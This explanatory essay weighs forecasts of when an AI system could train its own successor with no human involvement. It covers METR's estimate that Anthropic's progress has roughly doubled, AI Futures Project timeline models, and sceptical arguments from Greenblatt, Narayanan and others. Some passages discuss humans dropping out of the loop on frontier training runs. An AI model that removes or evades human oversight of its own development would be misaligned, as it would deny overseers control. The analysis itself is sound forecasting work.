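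The argument would fail if the faster pace were a single jump that is already over. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be read that way, with a leap at Claude Mythos Preview and the old rate otherwise. He thinks the unreleased internal models in METR's data rule out this reading, because they continue the faster trend and bring the estimated speed-up to about 1.9. He adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

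Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) was more guarded about the date. He put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He pointed out that with exponential growth, a small change in acceleration can move the dates a great deal. He would still be surprised if 2028 ended without something close to such a system, assuming nobody slows down.

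### Can models supply the ideas?

Clark kept his figure for 2027 low because models had not yet shown much creativity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks this lack of creativity matters less than Clark supposed. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years off, and possibly only months. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, as well as the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize.

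Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. He replies that models solved a famous problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a proof that teaches nothing is worth little to them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may be enough to find many such changes. They may even have been enough to find the transformer, Clark's example of a rare idea. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from what they already knew.

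The analogy with mathematics is a good answer to the claim that automated research must wait for genius-level AI, but it accounts less well for the computing power research requires. A computer can check a proof in minutes on ordinary hardware, so a model can try thousands of approaches to a theorem, but showing that a new training method still helps at full scale can take a large share of a company's chips. The analogy holds only if small experiments predict the results of large ones well, so it fails for improvements that appear only at scale.

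### Extending Anthropic's automation figures

Another argument for 2027 is based on task counts rather than speed. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the work will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. As a rough check, a straight line through the published shares rises 25 percentage points every six months and reaches about 93% at the end of 2027.

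The line holds only if the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first. Companies hand over the easiest work first, and the remaining work is likely to include the judgment that models have been worst at. If so, the share would rise quickly and then level off below 100%. Claude could also lead a task while a person still checked it, which Clark's event rules out.

Todd had been more cautious in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he accepted an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive and concluded that this made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives nearly the same answer. √1.6 is 1.26, and if compute multipliers supply two thirds of growth, overall progress is 1.18 times as fast. So Cotra agrees with Todd's earlier post about how much a given uplift speeds up progress, but they differ over how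 large the uplift is. It may well have grown between the two posts.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed model supporting an early date, and its forecasts have moved the most. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030, largely because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one.

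By August the forecasters wanted a better yardstick, because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, amounts to full automation of coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is the uplift today, *U*\* the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and *D* the doubling time of the excess, then

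time remaining = *D* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. Reaching the milestone would then take log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Starting instead from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April moves the date to September 2027. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thinks is too low, moves it to May 2029. The doubling time also rests on staff surveys. It would barely change if workers always exaggerated by the same proportion, but if they exaggerated more each time, the trend would look faster than it is.

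After weighing this method with two others, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, Kokotajlo put his median date for the Automated Coder's arrival at November 2027, Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. All three were far from certain, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance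 of arriving before 2028.

A Superhuman AI Researcher could almost certainly do what Clark describes, since human teams trained successor models for years without much help from AI. It could happen even earlier, because a model might not need to be better at research than the best people to train a successor. If the group is right, the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 is therefore above 50%, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

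The November update reaches its dates in several ways, each with its own weak point.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The past year's pace continues without speeding up | Higher capability scores stop bringing better taste |
| Extend staff-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff exaggerate no more than before | Uplift levels off while people remain in the process |
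| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate | A stubborn remainder of judgment |
| Extend the uplift gained per point of capability score | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding a larger factor than the last | The effect of the latest models was exceptional |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating | A shortage of compute for experiments |
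| Full model, using only simulated histories that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 | The 1.7 is right, and so is the structure of the model | AI caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks |

Most of these dates fall in the second half of 2027, but the methods are not independent. They all rely on evidence about what is happening at Anthropic, much of which is METR's report or the staff's own estimates. The automation method is essentially the same as Todd's extrapolation. Davidson's model gives an early date only if software improvements can sustain an acceleration, which he thinks "could still go either way".

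The full model is less trustworthy than its detail suggests. In August, the version with Kokotajlo's settings gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times or more by November. A miss that large suggests that something in the model was wrong. The forecasters say so, but they have not settled on an explanation. Discarding the simulated histories that failed to match and taking the date from the unusual ones that remain does not fix a faulty assumption that all of them share. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2 times in May, makes the model predict slower progress. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and a true value near the bottom would fit the August model much better.

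The straight-line method is the most robust of the group because it doesn't depend on compounding. If Anthropic's capabilities are still improving at about twice the old pace in the summer of 2027, rather than three or four times, the feedback loop is weaker than Cotra's extrapolation requires. A Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year would still be possible on the straight-line trend alone, as long as research taste had kept improving along with the scores.

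## The case that it takes longer

A person can accept most of the evidence for rapid progress and still think Clark's 60% is too high. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the clearest example, because he attaches numbers to well-defined events and has run many trials of AI agents himself. He put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026. By full automation he means that firing every person who does the work would slow it by only about 5%. He gave 30% to parity, a weaker condition in which the leading company would lose less by firing all those people than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for parity was early 2031.

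He had recently moved towards earlier dates. Before 2026 he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at around 15%. In November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's official prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which he took to include automated AI research. By August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. That puts him only two or three years from Clark. His figures mostly leave out a deliberate slowdown, which would push his dates later.

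Many other critics dispute a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion, neither of which Clark's event requires. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues for scepticism about recursive self-improvement. To argue against Clark's date, a critic has to give a reason why the work will still need people.

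### The slowest part sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project goes 10 times as fast and no faster, however good the AI becomes at its own part. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before,

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives an upper limit on the speed-up, because AI takes time too. If AI does its 90 days of work only 10 times as fast, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, and the speed-up is a little over 5.

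The remainder matters even more for Clark's forecast than for speed, because the event he predicts requires "no people", which means that *p* equals 1. A company that has automated 90% of its research and works 10 times as fast has not met that condition, because people still do the last 10%. At 99% automation, the company could work 100 times as fast and still not meet it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) even assumes that AI approaches 100% automation without ever reaching it. METR chose that assumption to be conservative, so the model is not evidence that the last 1% is out of reach.

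In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI let staff at AI companies do many particular tasks in a third to a tenth of the time, but made engineering as a whole only 1.6 times as fast. That would happen if AI made 47% of the work five times as fast and didn't speed up the rest. He added that staff had shifted towards work that AI does well, including less valuable work, so the time saved on their current tasks overstates the company's gain.

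Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who with Sayash Kapoor has argued that AI is a "normal technology", doubts that the human share of the work will shrink to nothing. In a note responding to Anthropic's September figures on automation, he predicts that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will keep the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. If he is right, people would still be doing that work even if Claude led 100% of tasks, a level that Todd's extrapolation suggests it will nearly reach by the end of 2027. Anthropic's chart also has a higher level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task and stood at 0%. Narayanan points out that even 100% at that level would not mean AI was building its own successor.

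His precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, he writes, but they still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He does not rely on current agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgment, because he thinks AI might soon overcome them. His argument is therefore harder to refute with a better model, but it depends heavily on one precedent. Engineers may have kept their jobs because the models of 2025 and 2026 could not do the rest of the work, in which case stronger models could change the outcome.

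The best reply to the slowest-part argument is that the last part is also the most valuable to automate. Automating the first 1% of the work raises its speed from 1 to 1.01, while going from 90% to 91% raises it from 10 to 11.1, a gain about 110 times as large. A company would therefore put its best people and models onto whatever was left. The remainder may also shrink if AI can do the job differently. In his trials on safety research, Greenblatt often made up for an agent's poor judgment by having it carry out a project much more thoroughly than a person would.

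How much work AI has yet to take over depends on the disputed uplift. If the remaining work goes no faster than before, an uplift of *U* means AI has taken over at least 1 − 1/*U* of the old work. Cotra's tenfold uplift would mean at least 90%, while Tadepalli's 1.3 would mean at least 23%. The lack of a clear bottleneck at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz stresses, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small amount of human work becomes a noticeable bottleneck only when nearly everything else is fast.

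### Judgment that is hard to check

AI improves fastest at work whose results a program can check, and Greenblatt thinks checking helps in two ways. During training, a company can reward the model automatically for good answers. When the model is at work, it can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so a foolish decision rarely ruins the project. A model can also train on tasks that the company can check but the model can't. Greenblatt thinks that being unable to check its own work hurts the model's performance far more than the work also being hard to check in training.

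In spring he estimated that models' 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas as on METR's tasks. He had predicted a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same model's horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times as long on the first kind of work as on tasks inside AI companies.

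Greenblatt saw a similar difference when he gave one agent system several large jobs. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 working years, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. When he asked it to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised well, it made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. These are a few trials by one person, and the research task was hard for people too, but Clark's event would require a model to find and choose ideas on its own.

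Much of AI research is hard to check in this way. A model can check whether its fast version of a program gives the same output as the slow one, but it may need another expensive training run to check whether a new method improves training at full scale. To use scarce chips as well as the best experts do, a model would need research taste as good as theirs, which Greenblatt judged to be "at least several years away at the current rate of progress". He suspects that taste comes largely from pretraining, which he thinks improves two or three times more slowly than AI overall. But he said pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, and METR's data from Anthropic are consistent with a speedup of some kind.

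John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is doubtful because researchers have tried for years to get models to train and improve new AI systems, with minor improvements and no big creative leaps, as he told the Associated Press in September. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, says in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). The record Thickstun describes is a good reason not to treat every self-training experiment as a breakthrough. It is less useful for predicting what will happen by 2028, because the earlier attempts used much weaker models.

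Greenblatt gives the best reply to the argument from checking. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI research is easier to check than it looks. A company can give a model eight chips and ask it to train a small network to a set standard in less time, and it can train models on huge numbers of these small problems. In one way, AI research is easier to check than mathematics, because a model trying to halve the training time can measure its progress, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another.

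Patel, who was interviewing Greenblatt and had not yet changed his mind, objected that the most valuable discoveries don't come from such problems. His example was scaling laws, the regular relationship between the size of a training run and the quality of the resulting model. Somebody had to think of looking for them, and the benefit came much later, in larger models. Greenblatt answered that scaling laws are a simple idea compared with the deep ideas of mathematics, and that models mainly lack a feel for the details of experiments.

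Their underlying disagreement was about how well skill learned on small experiments carries over to large ones. Greenblatt expected the transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He thought that models could already match mediocre researchers, but that mediocre researchers contribute little. Someone who expects full automation in 2027 has to believe either that the transfer is better than he thought or that a large amount of mediocre research is enough. Greenblatt partly accepts the second view, since he says much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, but he expected people to keep supplying the ideas and some of the taste.

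### From a demonstration to a frontier training run

Clark thinks a model below the frontier could train its successor in 2027. Even if that happens, a sceptic can expect developers to keep people in charge of their largest training runs for years afterwards.

METR's success curves give a rough idea of the delay between a convincing demonstration and dependable use. The early Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 5.6 times as long at 50% reliability as at 80%. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, models would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in about nine months. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, this would take nearly a year and a half. If the curve is extended to 99% reliability, the horizon would have to grow about 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings, which would take about two and a half years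 at the faster pace and almost five at the slower one. These delays are only illustrative, but they show how a convincing demonstration in 2027 might not lead to dependable use until after 2028.

Developers want that reliability because training runs are expensive. Suppose a frontier training run costs $500 million, and removing all human oversight raises the chance of wasting it by 2 percentage points. The expected loss rises by $10 million, enough to pay for a sizeable team to watch the run. A sensible company would keep the team even if its model usually managed without help. Greenblatt found that even a person with little knowledge of a project could help agents substantially by noticing errors the agents had missed or accepted.

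He also gives an example of how long practical details can delay an idea. He thinks researchers could probably have used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-3, a model from 2020, to reason step by step, with fairly interesting results in mathematics. OpenAI's o1, which made the method famous, came out in 2024. In between, researchers had to find good settings, fix bugs and get enough computing power. The example supports the sceptics' view that methods mature slowly, but AI now supplies bug-free code and quick experiments, so the next such delay may be much shorter.

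There are two better replies to the argument from reliability. The first is that horizons can grow faster and faster once models are good enough at repairing their own mistakes. Greenblatt thinks so, and believes this has already begun on easily checked software tasks. If the same happened in research, the delays calculated above would be too long. The second reply is that only one developer has to take the risk. According to ABC News, Elon Musk said in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" for the Grok models of his company xAI. Clark also describes an ability, so a model that could do the whole job would meet his description even if a cautious company kept people watching, though a model that often ruined expensive runs would not.

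### What forecasting panels expected

Surveys of forecasters generally point to later dates than Clark's, but none of the surveys below asked about his event. The most relevant was a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, published in August 2025 (METR, 2025). It surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. Only one of the 8 experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the group did not represent AI experts in general.

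Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, within some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require three times the earlier rate of progress for two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The two-year period must begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029, so if a model first trained its successor in late 2028, Clark would be right but the answer to this question could still be no.

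| When forecasters answered | Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2025 | Threefold acceleration for two years before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| By August 2025 | The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| April–May 2026 | A model completes software tasks of 8 hours or more with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
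| April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The second row is the most informative here. Both groups thought threefold acceleration unlikely by the deadline, even if AI outdid people on month-long research projects. They may have had the slowest-part argument in mind, or may have thought there was too little time left. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could change these medians considerably.

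The 2026 figures come from a larger panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This covers much more than AI research, so a median forecast of 2050 is compatible with AI research being automated far earlier. The forecast about 8-hour tasks is more relevant, because someone who expects a model to reach that level only in 2030 can hardly expect one to train a frontier successor alone in 2028.

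Those who expect an earlier date can reply that the panel has underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert substantially underestimated progress on a hard programming test, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert's forecast of an 8-hour horizon in 2030 also looks likely to be too late. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same shape as Mythos Preview's, its 50% horizon of one work week implies an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, already close to the 8 hours forecast for 2030.

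### What METR's November report changes

Every forecast in this section predates METR's report that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Patel and the AI Futures Project have since moved to earlier dates, but some critics were not persuaded. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that Anthropic commissioned the report, withheld the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to trust the estimate less, but not to think the true figure is low.

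Narayanan and Thickstun commented in September, before the new evidence appeared. Narayanan's main argument could still hold, because he distinguishes faster progress from self-improvement. But his precedent would look weaker, because he expected automation to bring moderate gains, as it had in software engineering, and a doubling caused mostly by AI is more than moderate.

Greenblatt's August dates also came before the report, but he had said in advance what would change his mind. In April, in the Redwood Research post on Mythos, he wrote that if AI were really making Anthropic's staff 4 times as productive, his median for parity would move from five years away to perhaps two and a half. At the time he thought the true uplift was about 1.55. For an uplift *U*, he used much the same formula as Cotra, with slightly more weight on labour:

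overall acceleration = ⅔ × *U*^0.55 + ⅓

An uplift of 4 gives an acceleration of about 1.75. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of about 3.7, nearly the level Greenblatt had named. Two and a half years from November 2026 is spring 2029, so someone who kept to his April reasoning and accepted the 1.7 would put the chance of parity by the end of 2028 at a little less than even, and the chance of full automation somewhat lower. Greenblatt may read METR's evidence differently, especially if he thinks extra computing power explains part of the speed-up. But his April rule now implies a probability higher than 26% and still lower than Clark's 60%.

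## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Greenblatt's April rule, Cotra's extrapolation and the AI Futures Project's new dates all depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Clark's date requires a sharp break in the trend if progress is only 1.2 times as fast with AI, but a much smaller change if it is nearly twice as fast, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests. Estimates from controlled trials, staff surveys, counts of code and benchmark trends range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they measure different things.

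### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

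METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. But METR did learn when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which outsiders cannot work out from product launches. With these dates, it could put unreleased and public models on one timeline.

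Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up in the same way.

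### Comparing two slopes

METR's main public evidence is a graph of AECI scores over time. An index of this kind assumes that each model has an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and that the model's share of correct answers is

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *k* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this curve to many models and benchmarks at once gives each model a single score, *C*, even if the models were evaluated on different benchmarks.

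The next step is to fit one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it, and compare how steeply they rise:

acceleration = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

METR estimated that the slope after the break was 1.9 times the slope before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws the graph, puts the recent slope at 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before the break. At those rates, Anthropic now gains in one year what used to take nearly two.

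The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method adds further uncertainty because the scale has no natural unit. When a new model passes tasks that every earlier model failed, its estimated gain in ability depends on how much harder those tasks are assumed to be than the rest. METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies and got accelerations from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

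When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with those developers misleading but leave 1.9 largely unaffected.

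A single jump can also steepen a fitted slope and be mistaken for a lasting change. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds 10 more, it gains 25 that year and seems to be moving 1.7 times as fast, but the next year it goes back to 15. Like Mowshowitz, METR thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and a change of slope, the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 if the change began ten weeks later. On this reading, the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The refits are informal, but they suggest that the jump explains only part of METR's 1.9.

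### How much of it comes from AI

The slope alone does not show how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative explanation. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the excess over the old pace, a total speedup of 1.9 times means that AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, the figure that the AI Futures Project uses. With a total speedup of 1.4 times, the result is 1.3.

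METR calls the 80% a subjective and substantially uncertain estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. dprkay counts eleven researchers quoted in the assessment, two of whom mentioned hiring.

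The blogger nostalgebraist later proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, based on the public Epoch index. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough to cause it. Anthropic's speed-up might therefore be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

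This is compatible with METR's view of how the acceleration began but challenges its view of why the faster pace has continued. OpenAI's models kept improving along the steeper line after 2024, so a lasting change of slope does not require help from AI. METR's 80% must be based on other evidence, most of which is not public. Future scores could help separate the two explanations, because the line should keep getting steeper if AI is helping more and more, and stay straight if the cause was a single improvement in training.

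### Bottlenecks and redactions

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Possible bottlenecks include shortages of chips or data. The finding covers one company for one year, so a bottleneck could still appear in 2028, before Clark's deadline.

The finding also mainly concerns AI that helps people do research. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions entirely by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

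Outsiders cannot check much of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's best evidence to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

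The redactions prevent other people from finding mistakes in METR's judgment, but they do not make that judgment less informed, because Anthropic did not control METR's methods or conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public graph. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A reader who trusts METR should therefore move towards its estimate of 2 and keep its wide range.

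Anthropic had explained its general approach three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people and some, including details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore get deep access and publish reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is sensible for dangerous information, but it has a drawback for judging the speed of AI research, because outsiders would need the details of compute and training to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

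### Anthropic's own estimates in 2026

Before METR's visit, most public evidence about Anthropic came from the company itself. Its risk reports assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, including by automating research and development. The February report concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

METR accepted Anthropic's low rating of the risk from automated R&D with Opus 4.6, largely because METR's own tests, and the absence of public reports to the contrary, suggested that the model could not do research and development in key areas. But METR found Anthropic's evidence for the rating inadequate. It criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could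 accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

Staff surveys remained hard to interpret. wunan, a LessWrong user, passed on figures from November 2025 in which the median heavy user at Anthropic reported an uplift of 2 and the mean was above 3. By April 2026 the company reported a fourfold gain in productivity alongside Claude Mythos Preview. It also said, in a passage Kwa quotes, that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering execution rather than research judgment. The two statements are compatible because uplift measures staff productivity, while acceleration measures the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research complained that readers could not interpret the fourfold figure without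 knowing what Anthropic had asked or how long people had spent answering. It suggested that Anthropic leave such surveys out if it did not think they meant much.

In June, *When AI builds itself* reported that code merged per active contributor had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Merged code is finished code added to the company's shared code, so this measure of output leaves out code that people try and throw away. It also doesn't measure how useful the merged code is.

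The next risk report came out in mid-August and covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once every new model passes a test, the test can't show that a model is safely below a threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the merged code. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

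Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the width of METR's own range, 1.3 to 3, but it mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2.

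METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it judged that the public report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

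According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its documentation for a Haiku model gave an estimate of about 1.7. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had tried to assess whether AI was already dramatically accelerating the company's research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five test tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The November assessment used far more data, so its higher figure does not by itself show that progress sped up after September.

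### Kwa's argument from code

Kwa's note of 8 July tries to turn the eightfold rise in code into an uplift. He divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and first combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = *code*^*a* × *other work*^(1 − *a*)

In this model, *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at about half, roughly the median answer from people he asked. He cautiously assumes that AI doesn't help with their other work. An eightfold increase in code would then give an uplift of 8^½ ≈ 2.8. The uplift stays above 2 as long as *a* is more than a third.

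Code and other work may not combine in this way. Perhaps extra code is nearly useless without extra thought, or perhaps researchers can replace a lot of thought by running more experiments. Kwa therefore tries a more general function with a number σ for how easily one kind of work substitutes for the other. When AI makes each hour of coding *s* times as productive and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift *U* and the growth in code *M* are

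*U* = [½ × *s*^(σ − 1) + ½]^(1 / (σ − 1)) and *M* = *s*^σ × *U*^(1 − σ)

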